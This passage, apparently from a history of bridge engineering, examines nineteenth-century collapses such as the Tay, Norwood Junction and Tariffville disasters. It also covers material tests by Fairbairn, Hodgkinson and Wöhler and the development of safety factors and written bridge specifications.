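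A gale of 90 miles an hour, Pinsdorf's figure for that night, exerts roughly 30 to 40 pounds per square foot on a flat surface by modern formulas. Airy's estimate was therefore far too low, and the committee's was generous, especially for a bridge too large for a single gust to hit all at once. But Airy's low estimate cannot fully explain the collapse. If Bouch had braced the piers for 10 pounds with a factor of safety of four, sound bracing should have withstood about 40 pounds. The bad lugs probably mattered at least as much as the low wind estimate.

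The new allowance would not have exposed a bad lug, but it forced designers to use much heavier bracing. This sways less both under trains and in a gale, so it helped against both suspected causes. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, the engineers who took over the Forth crossing from Bouch, designed it for the full 56 pounds. Some of the iron and steel this took must have been unnecessary, but the estimate of the wind was so uncertain in 1881 that the extra was justified.

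### Norwood Junction, 1891

On 1 May 1891 a cast-iron girder bridge near Norwood Junction, in south London, broke under an express from Brighton. Nobody died. The girder had a large flaw inside the casting, where an inspector could not have seen it.

This happened 44 years after the Dee bridge collapse, when the danger was already known. Engineers knew in the 1840s that large castings often had hidden flaws, and Pole wrote in 1864 that the problem was worse in thicker castings. The Commission had published its tests on cast iron, and another cast-iron railway bridge had failed at Inverythan, in Scotland, in 1882.

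After the Dee bridge collapsed, engineers had mostly learned to avoid one particular design. Stephenson wrote in 1859 that this was the only known failure of a trussed girder, and that wrought iron had replaced the type entirely. Plain cast-iron girders escaped much of the blame because they lacked the trussed girder's awkward combination of rods and castings. The *Railway* article, written after the Commission's report, still called them the cheapest and most common kind of iron bridge on the railways. Yet they had the more basic weakness, because only cast iron resisted the tension in their bottom flanges.

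Old bridges were also a harder problem than new ones. An engineer could specify wrought iron for the next bridge with little extra trouble, but replacing a girder that had carried trains for thirty years meant closing the line and spending money on a bridge that seemed to work. British companies began replacing their remaining cast-iron girders in large numbers only after Norwood. By then the heaviest engines weighed about twice as much as those of the 1840s.

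### Does engineering advance through failure?

Petroski argues that engineers learn more from failure than from success. When a new type of bridge works, they build longer and lighter versions of it and stop checking the assumptions behind the first ones. Eventually a version goes beyond what those assumptions allow and falls. The collapse reveals the mistake, and engineers correct it or move to another type.

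John Roebling is a good example of a designer who learned from failure. Wind and marching soldiers had brought down several early suspension bridges, and Roebling studied these collapses before designing his own. He had no full theory of how wind moves a bridge, but knowing that it could was enough for him to add diagonal stays to keep the deck from moving. Twentieth-century designers thought the stays unnecessary and left them out, and in 1940 a moderate gale destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

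Petroski also draws on work by Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, who noticed that famous collapses came about thirty years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and a box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in 1970. He suggests that thirty years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why their predecessors were careful. Pinsdorf reports that the engineer Robert Scanlan dismissed the idea.

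Scanlan was probably right about the dates. The list leaves out Ashtabula and Norwood Junction, and anyone free to choose among dozens of collapses can find five at regular intervals. Petroski expected the next collapse around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. No such bridge fell, and he instead counted two footbridges, in London and Paris, that swayed alarmingly but did not collapse. The Tay also does not fit the story of overreach very well, since by his own account none of its spans was longer than engineers had built before. The broader argument, that success makes designers less careful, has better support and does not depend on a thirty-year cycle.

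Learning from a collapse also depends on engineers finding the right cause. If the Dee jury had accepted Stephenson's claim that a derailment was to blame, railways might have fitted guard rails and kept the girders. Warnings can also be about the wrong dangers. Before work on the Tay Bridge began, a farmer called Patrick Matthew predicted disaster from earthquakes, ships, the scouring of the riverbed and a top-heavy structure. Only the last had much to do with the bridge's collapse, and anyone who had acted on the others would have spent money on the wrong problems.

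Collapses can kill people, so it is also better to learn from smaller signs when they are available. Painters on the Dee bridge had measured a girder sinking by up to five inches, and one casting had already cracked. If someone had collected such reports from every trussed girder in Britain, engineers might have seen the pattern before anyone died. But a cracked casting did not lead to an inquest, because inquests deal with deaths.

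The government inspector who passed the Dee Bridge disliked trussed girders, but he virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many others like it seemed to be working. Suppose there were twenty such bridges and each had stood for four years. Even if each had a 3.7 per cent chance of falling every year, there would be a one in twenty chance that none had fallen yet. At that rate, nearly a third would fall within ten years.

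Vose made much the same point about load tests and years of service, which American bridge companies and town officials liked to cite as proof of safety. Holding up a train proves that a bridge is stronger than the train's weight requires, but not by how much. The Dee girders carried the 90-ton test load and fell seven months later. The Ashtabula bridge stood for eleven years with a factor of safety as low as 1.2 in places before it fell.

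## Deliberate tests and better metal

An engineer can find out exactly how much load a bridge will bear by breaking it, but cannot do this to a bridge in use. In a deliberate test, the engineer instead breaks a model or a spare part, without putting anyone at risk. The engineer can then repair it, change one thing and break it again, which investigators of the Dee bridge collapse could not do with a shattered girder.

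A test can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to calculate. But the engineer has to choose test conditions that resemble real service, and a new girder in a workshop is not exposed to rot, floods or derailed trains.

### The Britannia tubes

In April 1845 Robert Stephenson asked William Fairbairn whether trains could run through a huge wrought-iron tube across the Menai Strait. Stephenson had in mind a round or egg-shaped tube, held up partly by chains. Fairbairn broke 24 small tubes at his works in London, most of them 17 to 30 feet long. According to Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn*, nine were round, five oval and ten rectangular, and the rectangular ones did best.

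Fairbairn's most revealing test used one square tube, with one face about twice as thick as the opposite face. With the thin face on top, the tube crumpled under 3,788 pounds. Fairbairn turned it over, and it held 7,148 pounds before the bottom tore. Dempsey, in *Tubular and Other Iron Girder Bridges* (1850), calculated from published figures for solid iron that a wrought-iron girder needed twice as much metal at the bottom as at the top. But the tubes needed more at the top, because a thin plate in compression buckles long before the iron crushes.

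Fairbairn brought in Eaton Hodgkinson, who had tested columns, to work out how to apply the results to a full-size bridge. Hodgkinson broke three rectangular tubes of the same length, depth and width, but with plates of different thickness.

| Plate thickness (inches) | Breaking load (tons) | Stress at failure (tons per sq. in.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 57.5 | 19.2 |
| 0.272 | 22.75 | 14.5 |
| 0.124 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

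If the iron had crushed or torn, the stress at failure would have been about the same in all three tubes. Instead, plates about four times as thick made the tube ten times as strong. Hodgkinson concluded that only experiments could supply the right stress for a given thickness. He was right for his time, since the mathematician G. H. Bryan did not publish a theory of how flat plates buckle until 1891. But Hodgkinson could still calculate a better thickness for the top of the middle tube. With the new top, the tube held 32.5 tons, and its top and bottom failed together.

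Fairbairn next built a one-sixth scale model with a 75-foot span and a top made of square cells to resist buckling. Between July 1846 and April 1847 Stephenson's team broke it six times by hanging iron from the middle, and repaired it after each of the first five. Edwin Clark, Stephenson's chief assistant on the bridge, recorded the results.

| Test | Change since the last test | Breaking load (tons) | What failed |
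|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 35.5 | Bottom tore |
| 2 | Thicker bottom | 43.3 | Sides buckled |
| 3 | Upright stiffeners on the sides | 56.3 | Bottom tore |
| 4 | Thicker bottom | 66.1 | Bottom tore |
| 5 | Thicker bottom | 68.5 | Bottom tore where the thickening stopped |
| 6 | Thickening carried further towards the ends | 86.1 | Top crushed |

The changes added little more than a ton to a tube of about five tons and made it 2.4 times as strong. The stiffeners weighed about a tenth of a ton, but the tube held 13 tons more with them. In the fourth test, Clark expected the bottom to hold about 77 tons. It tore at 66 tons, and the strips the team had just added turned out to be very poor iron.

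A tube six times as large in every dimension is 36 times as strong but weighs 216 times as much. In the last test the model held 86.1 tons and its own weight of 6.25 tons, which bends it as much as 3.1 tons at the middle would. The full-size tube would therefore hold 36 × 89.2, or about 3,210 tons, at the middle. Its own weight of 1,350 tons would count as 675 tons at the middle, leaving room for a load of 2,535 tons there or 5,070 tons spread along the span. Locomotives standing end to end on a 450-foot span would weigh about 450 tons. Hodgkinson had recommended keeping the chains as extra support, but Fairbairn thought them unnecessary, and Stephenson left them out.

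The team also laid the model on its side to test its resistance to wind. It held 12 tons at the middle and then returned to within a tenth of an inch of its original shape. That load bends the tube as much as a wind of about 160 pounds per square foot would. The figure is the same for a full-size tube, because its strength and the area of its side are both 36 times greater. After the Tay disaster, the government's committee asked for bridges to withstand 56 pounds per square foot.

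The tests had shown how to build a strong wrought-iron girder, but railways still needed builders who understood the results. Other builders copied the new girders without copying their proportions. Fairbairn complained in 1864 that many of the bridges that followed would come close to breaking under little more than twice their permanent load. Contractors bid by weight, and some used bad iron and did poor work.

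### Three million loads on a girder

The Royal Commission's tests had shown that repeated bending could break cast iron, but they did not show how a riveted wrought-iron girder would hold up under years of traffic. The Board of Trade asked Fairbairn to find out. He built a girder 16 inches deep with a 20-foot span, and calculated that it would break under 12 tons at the middle. From March 1860, a water-wheel lowered a weight onto the girder and lifted it off seven or eight times a minute, day and night.

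| Load, as a share of the calculated breaking load | Stress in the bottom flange (tons per sq. in.) | Number of loadings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.6 | 596,790 | No visible damage |
| 2/7 | 5.5 | 403,210 | No visible damage |
| 2/5 | 7.3 | 5,175 | Broke |
| 1/4, after repair | 4.6 | 3,124,100 | No visible damage |
| 1/3, after repair | 6.25 | 313,000 | Broke beside the patch |

The girder showed almost no sign that it would break. When loaded to a third of its breaking load, it sagged 0.20 inches at the start and the same amount after 237,000 loadings, a few weeks before it broke. An inspector who measured how far a bridge sagged under a train could have missed the same kind of damage.

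Fairbairn believed that Isambard Kingdom Brunel had been prepared to load bridges to a third or even two fifths of their breaking strength. At a hundred trains a day, a bridge reaches 5,175 loadings in 52 days and 313,000 in eight to nine years. At one train every five minutes, the traffic that Baker later said had broken girders of ordinary strength, it reaches 313,000 in three years. Brunel's margin would have been less dangerous on a long bridge, where much of the load is the bridge's own weight, which is constant.

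Fairbairn concluded that the Board's limit of 5 tons per square inch was ample. His results support this only narrowly, because the girder survived millions of loadings at 4.6 tons and broke at 6.25. He also estimated that a bridge loaded to a quarter of its strength would last 328 years at a hundred trains a day, which assumes it could take 12 million loadings, nearly four times as many as he had tried. He had only one girder, and earlier loadings may have weakened it before each break. These included 158 heavy loadings after the repair, when the machinery started by accident.

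### Wöhler's axles

August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock for a Prussian railway, began by measuring the loads on axles. From 1858 he fitted railway cars with a device that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 kilometres. Schütz (1996) reports in *A History of Fatigue* that the largest force was 1.33 times the force from the standing car. Wöhler took the life of an axle to be 200,000 miles. Since the largest bends came less than once a mile, he reasoned that an axle was safe if it could survive 200,000 of them.

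Wöhler then built machines to test what axles could survive. One turned a loaded axle, so that each point on its surface went from tension to compression and back with every turn. Others pulled, bent or twisted smooth and notched samples. He repeated the loads millions of times, according to the biographical article *Wöhler, August*. In his final report of 1870, he concluded that the range between the highest and lowest stress matters most.

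Wöhler's smooth bars survived repeated loads of up to about 0.6 of their strength, but Fairbairn's riveted girder broke at a third. The girder's earlier loadings may explain part of the difference, and the rivet holes probably explain much of the rest. Wöhler proposed a safety factor of two for a single load and another factor of two for repeated loading, but only for smooth parts. He wanted separate tests for riveted joints. An engineer who applied his results for smooth bars directly to a riveted bridge would have overestimated its strength.

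Neither man knew how repeated loading breaks metal. Wöhler recalled that people had blamed broken axles on crystals forming in the iron, and even on the earth's magnetism, before accepting that the axles were too weak. Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, says that engineers kept believing in crystallization for the rest of the century, although Rankine had questioned it in 1843. James Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey first saw the fine bands that form on the surface of repeatedly loaded metal in 1903. By then designers had been using safe limits from Wöhler's tests for decades. They could do this without knowing how the metal failed, as long as their parts resembled the ones he had broken.

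### Breaking full-size parts

American engineers wanted to test full-size bridge parts, most of which were far larger than the samples of Hodgkinson and Wöhler. A. H. Emery designed a machine in 1875 that the government installed at Watertown Arsenal, near Boston, in 1879. Its capacity was 800,000 pounds in tension and 1,000,000 in compression, according to a caption in the archive Digital Commonwealth. This was enough to break large bridge members. The end post in the earlier worked example carries 70.7 tons, and with a factor of safety of six it would break at about 950,000 pounds.

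In 1883 the arsenal tested 74 riveted wrought-iron columns. Fidler, in *On The Practical Design Of Columns And Struts Part 3*, describes some as 10, 15 and 20 feet long, built from rolled channels and plates, with pins at the ends. American trusses had struts much like these, so designers could learn more from the results than from Hodgkinson's tests on solid bars. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gaetano Lanza built a machine that could put 100,000 pounds on full-size beams, girders and trusses, according to the State Historical Society of Iowa.

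These tests came too late to explain any improvement before the 1880s. Charles Macdonald had called for better tests of struts after Ashtabula, but the Watertown columns were not tested until six years later. Bridges also outgrew the testing machines. The lower chords of the Quebec Bridge had to carry many times the force that Emery's machine could apply, so their designers had to extrapolate.

### From cast iron to steel

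Builders changed metals twice in the nineteenth century. The iron strengths in the table come from Dempsey and Clark, and the other figures are typical values.

| Metal | Main use in bridges | Breaking strength in tension (tons per sq. in.) | Stretch before breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | Arches from 1779; railway girders from the 1830s | 6.5–8 | Under 1% |
| Wrought iron | Large girders and trusses, from the late 1840s to the 1880s | 20–27 | 10–25% |
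| Mild steel | Most new large bridges, from the 1880s | 27–33 | 20–25% |

Wrought iron was about three times as strong as cast iron in tension, but its ability to stretch probably mattered just as much. A ten-foot wrought-iron bar could stretch by a foot or more before it broke, while a cast-iron one would snap after an inch at most. Force concentrates at sharp corners and the edges of holes. Wrought iron yields a little there and passes some of the load to the metal around it, but cast iron cracks. Petroski reports that the bolt holes in the Tay Bridge's lugs had been cast instead of drilled. The holes tapered, so each bolt pressed on only a small part of the cast iron.

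Steel came into use more slowly because it was expensive and unreliable. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a way to make it cheaply by blowing air through molten iron, but the process took only about twenty minutes and was hard to control. It also did not remove phosphorus, which makes steel brittle in the cold. Punching rivet holes could start cracks in the harder grades. When James Eads used steel for the arches of his St. Louis bridge, finished in 1874, the makers struggled to produce parts that would pass his tests. The slower open-hearth process gave steelmakers time to take samples and correct a batch, and in 1879 Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist showed how to remove the phosphorus. The Forth Bridge, finished in 1890, used more than 50,000 tons of steel.

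Testing helped to improve the metal as well as measure it, because a maker who knows that the customer will break a sample has good reason to control the process. In 1876 Wöhler proposed that German railways require minimum strengths for iron and steel, and he wanted official laboratories to check them. According to Schütz, the steelmakers of Germany and Austria protested violently in 1881, but without success.

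### Tariffville

Wrought iron could still be of poor quality. The railroad bridge at Tariffville, Connecticut, had two timber spans of 163 feet held together by upright iron rods. In January 1878 one span fell under a train with two engines, killing thirteen people. Vose blamed the iron in the rods. A heavy train could stress them to 22,000 pounds per square inch, which was less than half their breaking strength of 47,560 but more than their elastic limit of 19,000.

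Even good iron would have had little margin. The Cincinnati Southern Railway's minimum elastic limit of 25,000 pounds is only 14 per cent above that stress, and the stress was more than double what the civil engineers' committee recommended. Vose admitted that the rods were too small but did not think the bridge should have fallen for that reason.

The state's railroad commissioners thought the size of the rods mattered more. The builders had cut screw threads into the ends of the rods, which reduced their diameter there by a quarter of an inch or more. Griggs's *Tariffville Bridge Disaster* quotes the commissioners' remedy, which was to make the rods a quarter of an inch thicker and enlarge the ends before cutting the threads. This would have nearly doubled the useful area and reduced the stress to roughly 11,000 or 12,000 pounds, well within the elastic limit of even the bad iron.

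The threads may also help explain why the rods broke, since tough iron does not usually snap just from passing its elastic limit. By Wöhler's results, a smooth bar of this iron could bear about 28,500 pounds (0.6 × 47,560) repeatedly. The thinnest rods were 1¼ inches across, and the threads left at most an inch. If Vose's 22,000 pounds refers to the full thickness of such a rod, the stress at the threads was about 34,000 pounds, and the sharp grooves concentrated it further. Repeated loading could therefore have cracked the rods there within seven years. This is an inference from the figures, and nobody can test it now.

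The collapse may not have started in the rods. Eight of the twelve jurors blamed overstrained rods and rotten timber. The other four thought tests had shown the iron was good and blamed a derailment instead. The commissioners added that the rods were as large and strong as the average on similar bridges in the state. If weak rods were the cause, many other bridges in Connecticut were probably not much safer.

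### How much the metal can explain

Replacing timber with iron could by itself have lowered the failure rate a good deal. Vose thought that a dozen wooden bridges fell for every iron one. If three quarters of truss spans were wooden at the time, a wooden span was four times as likely to fall as an iron one. Clarke and colleagues put the wooden share at about a quarter by 1888. A drop from three quarters to a quarter would cut the average failure rate by 46 per cent. If nine tenths had been wooden at first, the cut would be only 17 per cent.

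Vose's and Cain's figures might imply a drop of a third for the early 1880s, which falls within this range, so the switch from timber could account for all of it. But Vose's ratio was a guess that covered roads as well as railroads. A new iron bridge also usually had a new design, and perhaps a better floor, so some of the benefit came from these changes.

No count gives a similar estimate for cast iron, but many of the famous collapses involved it. The girders at the Dee and Norwood Junction were cast iron, as were the lugs on the Tay Bridge and the flawed block at Ashtabula. Tougher metal in those places might have prevented some of the collapses, but it would not have made up for Bouch's weak bracing or Stone's weak diagonals.

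Heavier trains offset much of the strength gained from better metal. The six-square-inch bar in the first example carries 20,000 pounds of dead load and 40,000 of live load, with a factor of safety of six. If the live load doubles, the factor falls to 3.6. A steel bar of the same size that breaks at 30 tons per square inch raises the factor only to 4, and getting back to six takes about 50 percent more metal. Steel's extra strength was not enough by itself, so designers also had to allow for the heavier loads. The change from cast to wrought iron was a much bigger gain, because wrought iron was three times as strong in tension and could stretch before breaking.

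Better metal was itself partly a result of tests and collapses. The Dee collapse and the Britannia tests both helped end the use of cast iron in new long girders. Cheap steel is a partial exception, because Bessemer was looking for a better metal for guns and steelmakers found their first big market in rails. Steel would probably have become cheap even if no bridge had fallen. But bridge engineers still had to learn which steel was tough enough, how to make holes in it and how much stress it could take year after year, and they learned most of this by breaking samples.

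## Written loads, stress limits and specifications

When engineers broke samples of wrought iron, one might fail at 20 tons per square inch and another at 27. A fast train might bend a girder a tenth more than a standing one, or half as much again. Nobody knew how heavy locomotives would be in twenty years. Designers still had to choose a size for each bar. A written rule fixed in advance the load to design for and the stress to permit, with the stress far enough below the breaking point to cover these uncertainties. Engineers still work this way. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) notes how strange it is to calculate stresses to 0.01 per cent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 per cent.

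### A factor of six

According to Hansard, in June 1847, a month after the Dee bridge fell, the government's railway commissioners thought engineers had enough experience to use cast iron under a steady load but needed more experiments for railway bridges. The Royal Commission that followed asked leading designers how large a factor of safety should be. Their answers reportedly ranged from three to seven, and the Commission recommended six. The range is less certain than the recommendation because it comes from *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, a summary of a 2015 lecture. The lecturer named only one of the engineers, Charles Fox, and did not say which answer was his.

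*How To Compute The Dimensions And Form Of A Girder Or Beam* gives a reason for requiring a factor of safety of at least six in cast iron. A weight placed on a light beam all at once bends it as far as twice that weight would if added gradually. The beam sinks until the energy it stores equals the energy the weight has lost. A weight W that sinks a distance x loses energy Wx. The beam's resistance rises steadily from zero to some force F, so the beam stores Fx/2, and the two are equal when F = 2W. The Commission's experiments suggested that cast iron could safely hold a steady load of a third of its breaking weight. Doubling that factor of three for a sudden load gives six.

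The commissioners may not have reasoned this way. If they did, the factor of three came from tests and the factor of two from theory. A train does not load a bridge all at once, and Stokes calculated a much smaller increase for speed, so the doubling also left a margin for rough track and flawed castings.

Engineers adjusted the customary safety factor as their confidence changed. Fairbairn recalled that the designers of the Britannia and Conway tubes first aimed for a strength of six times the heaviest load, then raised this to eight because the method was new. After the tubes succeeded, six seemed ample for several years. Then badly proportioned imitations began to break down, and many engineers wanted eight or even ten. Brunel was apparently content with two and a half or three.

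### Brunel's objection

Brunel told the Commission in a letter of 13 March 1848 that he did not want it to lay down any rules. His son later printed the letter in *The Life of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Civil Engineer* (1870). Brunel feared that the commissioners would hold back progress by "recording and registering as law the prejudices or errors of today", and that they would collect good and bad opinions and give them all the same authority. He thought leading engineers would be too busy to keep fighting the rules, while an incompetent one could follow them to the letter and still blunder. He trusted competition and public opinion to keep engineers careful.

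Brunel's example was cast iron. He avoided it in bridges whenever he could, but he thought founders might one day learn to make it as trustworthy as wrought iron, or more so. A rule written in 1848 would then steer designers away from the better metal.

Fairbairn's 1864 paper is in effect a reply. Competition had encouraged contractors to sell weak bridges made of bad iron, and Fairbairn saw no prospect of improvement without a fixed principle of construction and "a standard measure of strength". He had the better case for ordinary bridges, because their buyers could not judge what they were getting. A stress limit also leaves the designer free to choose the bridge's shape, so it restricts invention less than Brunel feared, though it can still prevent the use of a new material.

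### Five tons for iron, six and a half for steel

*Working Stresses* gives the Board of Trade's rule that the heaviest possible load, added to the bridge's own weight, must not stress any wrought-iron part beyond 5 tons per square inch. Fairbairn asked the Board what principle the figure rested on, and the Board replied by restating the rule. Five tons is a quarter of 20 tons, a cautious figure for the breaking strength of wrought iron, so the limit probably came from dividing test results by a customary factor of four. Fairbairn's experiments on a riveted girder gave the limit some support, but only after the Board had adopted it.

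Fairbairn also objected to using the same stress limit for tension and compression. A girder whose top was too thin could fail at little more than half the stress its iron should bear. Designers partly dealt with this by keeping the limit at 5 tons in tension but allowing only 4 in compression.

The Board had no limit for steel until the late 1870s, when a committee of three engineers recommended 6.5 tons. According to *Bearing Strength*, ordinary steel broke at 29 to 35 tons, but the committee assumed 26 and divided by four, as for iron. The manual also says that British builders had used little steel because there was no official limit. This is the best evidence for Brunel's view. But American engineers had no Board of Trade and still built mostly in iron until the 1880s, so the price and unreliability of early steel probably mattered more.

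### What a factor of four really meant

The bottom chord in the earlier worked example carries 80 tons, so it needs 16 square inches of wrought iron at a stress limit of 5 tons per square inch, or 12.3 square inches of steel at 6.5 tons per square inch.

If the iron breaks at 20 tons per square inch, the chord breaks at 320 tons, four times its load. Fidler, in *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, puts the elastic limit at about half the breaking strength. Beyond 160 tons the chord would stretch permanently, so the useful margin is a factor of two. If the whole 80 tons came from a train, and that load were applied as suddenly as the energy argument assumes, the force would reach 160 tons, leaving no margin.

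A factor of safety based on breaking strength can also make bad iron look good. Vose explained that tough iron stretches and narrows before it breaks, while hard, poor iron keeps nearly its full thickness and may hold a greater load. He found that much of the iron in American bridges broke at 40,000 or 50,000 pounds per square inch but had an elastic limit as low as 18,000. At a working stress of 10,000 pounds, such iron has a factor of safety of four or five against breaking but only 1.8 against damage. A specification therefore has to set a minimum elastic limit as well as a minimum breaking strength.

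The same distinction matters for comparisons with today. Steel designers measure their safety factor of 1.67 to the stress at which the metal yields, close to its elastic limit. On that basis, the factor for good wrought iron at 10,000 pounds was about two and a half to three. The 2015 lecture contrasts 1.67 with the Commission's factor of six, which makes modern design look less cautious than it is.

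### Clarke, Reeves and Company, 1871

Early American specifications each covered a particular bridge and dealt mostly with material and workmanship. McKeel and Miller (2006), in *History of Early Bridge Specifications*, reprinted a survey of specifications attributed to the Virginia bridge engineer J. N. Clary. The earliest one Clary found for bridges in general was dated 1 March 1871 and came from Clarke, Reeves and Company, bridge-builders in Phoenixville, Pennsylvania. The document was partly an advertisement, because the firm was describing its own product, but it gave buyers figures they could check.

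The first clause set the load as two coupled locomotives of 65 tons each, including tenders, with 30 tons on the driving wheels in a space of 12 feet, followed by coal cars weighing 20 tons in every 22 feet. This is 5,000 pounds per foot under the driving wheels and about 1,800 under the cars. The firm took the weights from the heaviest trains then in use and needed theory only to find the worst position for them. It assumed a speed of at least 30 miles an hour but did not increase the weights to allow for it.

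The same clause limited stress to 10,000 pounds per square inch in tension and 7,500 in shear. Tests had shown that good iron broke at about 60,000 pounds, and dividing that figure by six was customary. For compression the firm used Gordon's formula, which combined theory with Hodgkinson's tests.

The second clause covered the iron. A sample bar had to hold 55,000 to 60,000 pounds per square inch before breaking and take no permanent stretch below 25,000 to 30,000. It also had to lengthen by 15 per cent before it broke, narrow by 25 per cent at the break, and bend cold through at least 90 degrees without cracking. These figures all came from testing, and together they excluded iron that was strong but brittle.

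The third clause dealt with workmanship. The firm rejected any bar whose length between pin-holes was wrong by more than 1/64 of an inch. This tolerance probably came from workshop practice, but a calculation shows why it mattered. Suppose two 20-foot bars share a load at an average stress of 10,000 pounds per square inch, and one is 1/64 of an inch shorter. The short bar pulls tight first and carries about 900 pounds more than the average. If it were an eighth of an inch shorter, its stress would be about 17,300 pounds and its partner's only 2,700, a severe overload that a correct truss calculation would not show.

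Two other requirements in this clause bear on the Tariffville disaster of 1878. The firm thickened the ends of screwed bars before cutting the threads, so that the threads did not weaken the bar. Connecticut's railroad commissioners recommended thicker ends after the collapse, but the firm had printed this requirement seven years earlier, at about the time the bridge was built. The clause also allowed for testing each bar by pulling it to 20,000 pounds per square inch and striking it with a hammer. The test would not harm good iron, because that stress is below its elastic limit, but the Tariffville rods would probably have failed.

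The last clause limited how far a bridge could sag under locomotives at 30 miles an hour to 1/1200 of its length, or two inches on a 200-foot span. Afterwards it had to return to its original shape. The fraction looks like a rule of thumb, but it roughly agrees with the stress limit. If both chords of a truss carry the same stress, then

sag ÷ span ≈ (stress ÷ stiffness) × (span ÷ depth) ÷ 4

A truss eight times as long as it is deep sags by about 1/1400 of its span when the train adds a stress of 10,000 pounds per square inch and the metal has a stiffness of 28 million pounds per square inch. The stretch of the diagonals adds a little more. A buyer could therefore use a measuring rod to catch a badly overstressed truss. But measuring the sag could not reveal damage from repeated loading, as Fairbairn's girder had shown.

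Clarke, Reeves left out wind, the design of the floor, and parts that are alternately pulled and pushed.

### Rules that followed the wrecks

In 1873 George Morison wrote the first printed specification for the iron bridges of a particular railroad, the Erie. It was meant to make bids comparable, because without a common load and stress limit a builder could offer the lowest price by offering the weakest bridge. Vose warned that a seller's printed specification might oblige the buyer to pay without committing the seller to anything.

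The American Society of Civil Engineers appointed a committee in 1875 because so many bridges were falling. Its members disagreed about enforcement but largely agreed on loads. For city bridges, the majority recommended at least 100 pounds per square foot on spans up to 60 feet, decreasing to 60 pounds on spans over 200 feet. For country roads, the recommended minimum decreased from 70 pounds to 40. These loads came from weighing people and wagons, and from a judgement about how often a crowd would fill a long bridge.

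A crowd could weigh more than the committee's figures allowed. The committee specified 50 pounds per square foot for a 150-foot country bridge, but the Dublin engineer Bindon Stoney had packed 58 people onto 57 square feet, a load of nearly 150 pounds per square foot. If a builder used the common highway limit of 15,000 pounds per square inch, and the bridge's own weight produced half of that stress, a crowd as dense as Stoney's would triple the other half. The total would reach 30,000, the elastic limit of the best iron. The extra load would use up the whole margin, leaving nothing for poor iron or a bad joint.

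For railroads, Vose gave loads that he described as substantially the committee's. They fell from 7,000 pounds per foot on a 12-foot span to 3,000 at 50 feet and 2,400 at 500 feet. Short spans had higher loads per foot because a locomotive can cover the whole of a short bridge but only part of a long one, and because speed has more effect on a short bridge. With these loads, the committee recommended the same tension limit, 10,000 pounds per square inch, that Clarke, Reeves had used.

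The Lake Shore & Michigan Southern, which owned the Ashtabula bridge, adopted specifications by Charles Hilton in 1877, the year after the bridge collapsed. They allowed 7,500 pounds per square inch in tension, so the 80-ton chord would need 23.9 square inches of iron instead of 17.9. In compression, where the investigators had found the Ashtabula bridge weakest, Hilton allowed a seventh of the breaking strength, whereas the Erie had allowed a fifth and the Cincinnati Southern a sixth. The timing suggests that Hilton was responding to the disaster, although other engineers were also tightening their rules.

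C. Shaler Smith, another bridge engineer, set a higher factor of safety for more slender struts because their strength was harder to predict. In an 1877 specification he set the factor at 4 + 6H/100, where H is the strut's length divided by its least width. A strut ten times as long as it was wide had a factor of 4.6, and one forty times as long had 6.4. Slender struts therefore needed more iron than they would have under his buckling formula alone.

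The Cincinnati Southern's engineer, G. Bouscaren, dealt with speed separately. In 1875 he added 10 to 30 per cent to the train's weight for parts that took the load suddenly. By 1890 he was adding 100 per cent for the shortest floor hangers. For girders he used

extra load = 50 × (1 − d/250) per cent

where d is half the length in feet. This gives 45 per cent for a 50-foot girder and 42.5 per cent for a 75-foot one. Judged by Turneaure's later measurements, the rule was about right for short girders and too cautious for longer ones.

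Specifications also led to new tests. In 1875 the four companies supplying the Cincinnati Southern's bridges tested iron columns and measured the stiffness of iron samples. In 1905 a committee of railway engineers traced the commercial testing of structural metal largely to these experiments and to the Erie's in 1873.

### Cooper's specifications, 1884 and 1890

Theodore Cooper helped write the Erie's rules in the late 1870s and then published specifications that any railroad could use. His 1884 edition had three classes of load, with engines of 72 to 85.5 tons, and listed the weight on each engine axle. By 1890 there were five classes, and the heaviest engine weighed 126 tons.

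Cooper did not explain where his rules of 1890 came from, so the sources in the table are inferences from the earlier history.

| Clause in the 1890 specification | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Two coupled engines, axle by axle, followed by a uniform train | Engines in use, with theory to find the worst position |
| Riveted chords in tension: 7,500 pounds per square inch for live load, 15,000 for dead load | Theory of sudden loads and tests of repeated ones |
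| Chord struts under live load: 8,000 − 30 × length ÷ radius of gyration | A straight line fitted to tests |
| Only 6,000 pounds per square inch on forged hangers | Experience of parts that take sudden loads |
| Sideways force of 450 pounds per foot on the bracing at track level | Custom and rough estimates of wind and vibration |
| Bracing strong enough for a sudden stop, with friction at a fifth of the weight on the wheels | Theory and measured friction |
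| Floor ties no more than 6 inches apart, with guard timbers beside the rails | Derailments |
| No cast iron in the main structure | Tests and failures |
| Joints stronger than the bars they connect | Tests of full-size parts |
| Parts open to inspection and painting | Experience of rust |
| Every part designed so that its forces can be accurately calculated | Theory |

The floor clause required any builder who accepted the contract to supply the safer floor Vose had been asking for. A derailed wheel could not drop through the floor's six-inch gaps, and the guard timber stood less than a foot outside the rail.

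Most American builders already avoided trusses with spare bars because the forces in them were hard to calculate, and the last clause in the table made this a rule.

Cooper's ban on closed sections is an example of what Brunel feared. The firm Clarke, Reeves made its struts from curved iron segments riveted into a tube, which resists buckling well for its weight. A brush couldn't reach the inside, but the firm said it could paint it by filling the tube with paint and draining it. The firm had built hundreds of spans and reported no serious trouble. Cooper's reason was sensible, since an inspector can't see rust inside a closed tube, but his rule excluded a strut with a good record.

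On the other hand, Cooper was a private consultant, and a railroad could change his clauses or ignore them. He also revised them in new editions in 1885, 1890, 1896 and 1901. The Board of Trade's limit was official and much harder to change. Brunel's objection therefore applies more strongly to a fixed public rule than to competing specifications.

### How often the load returns

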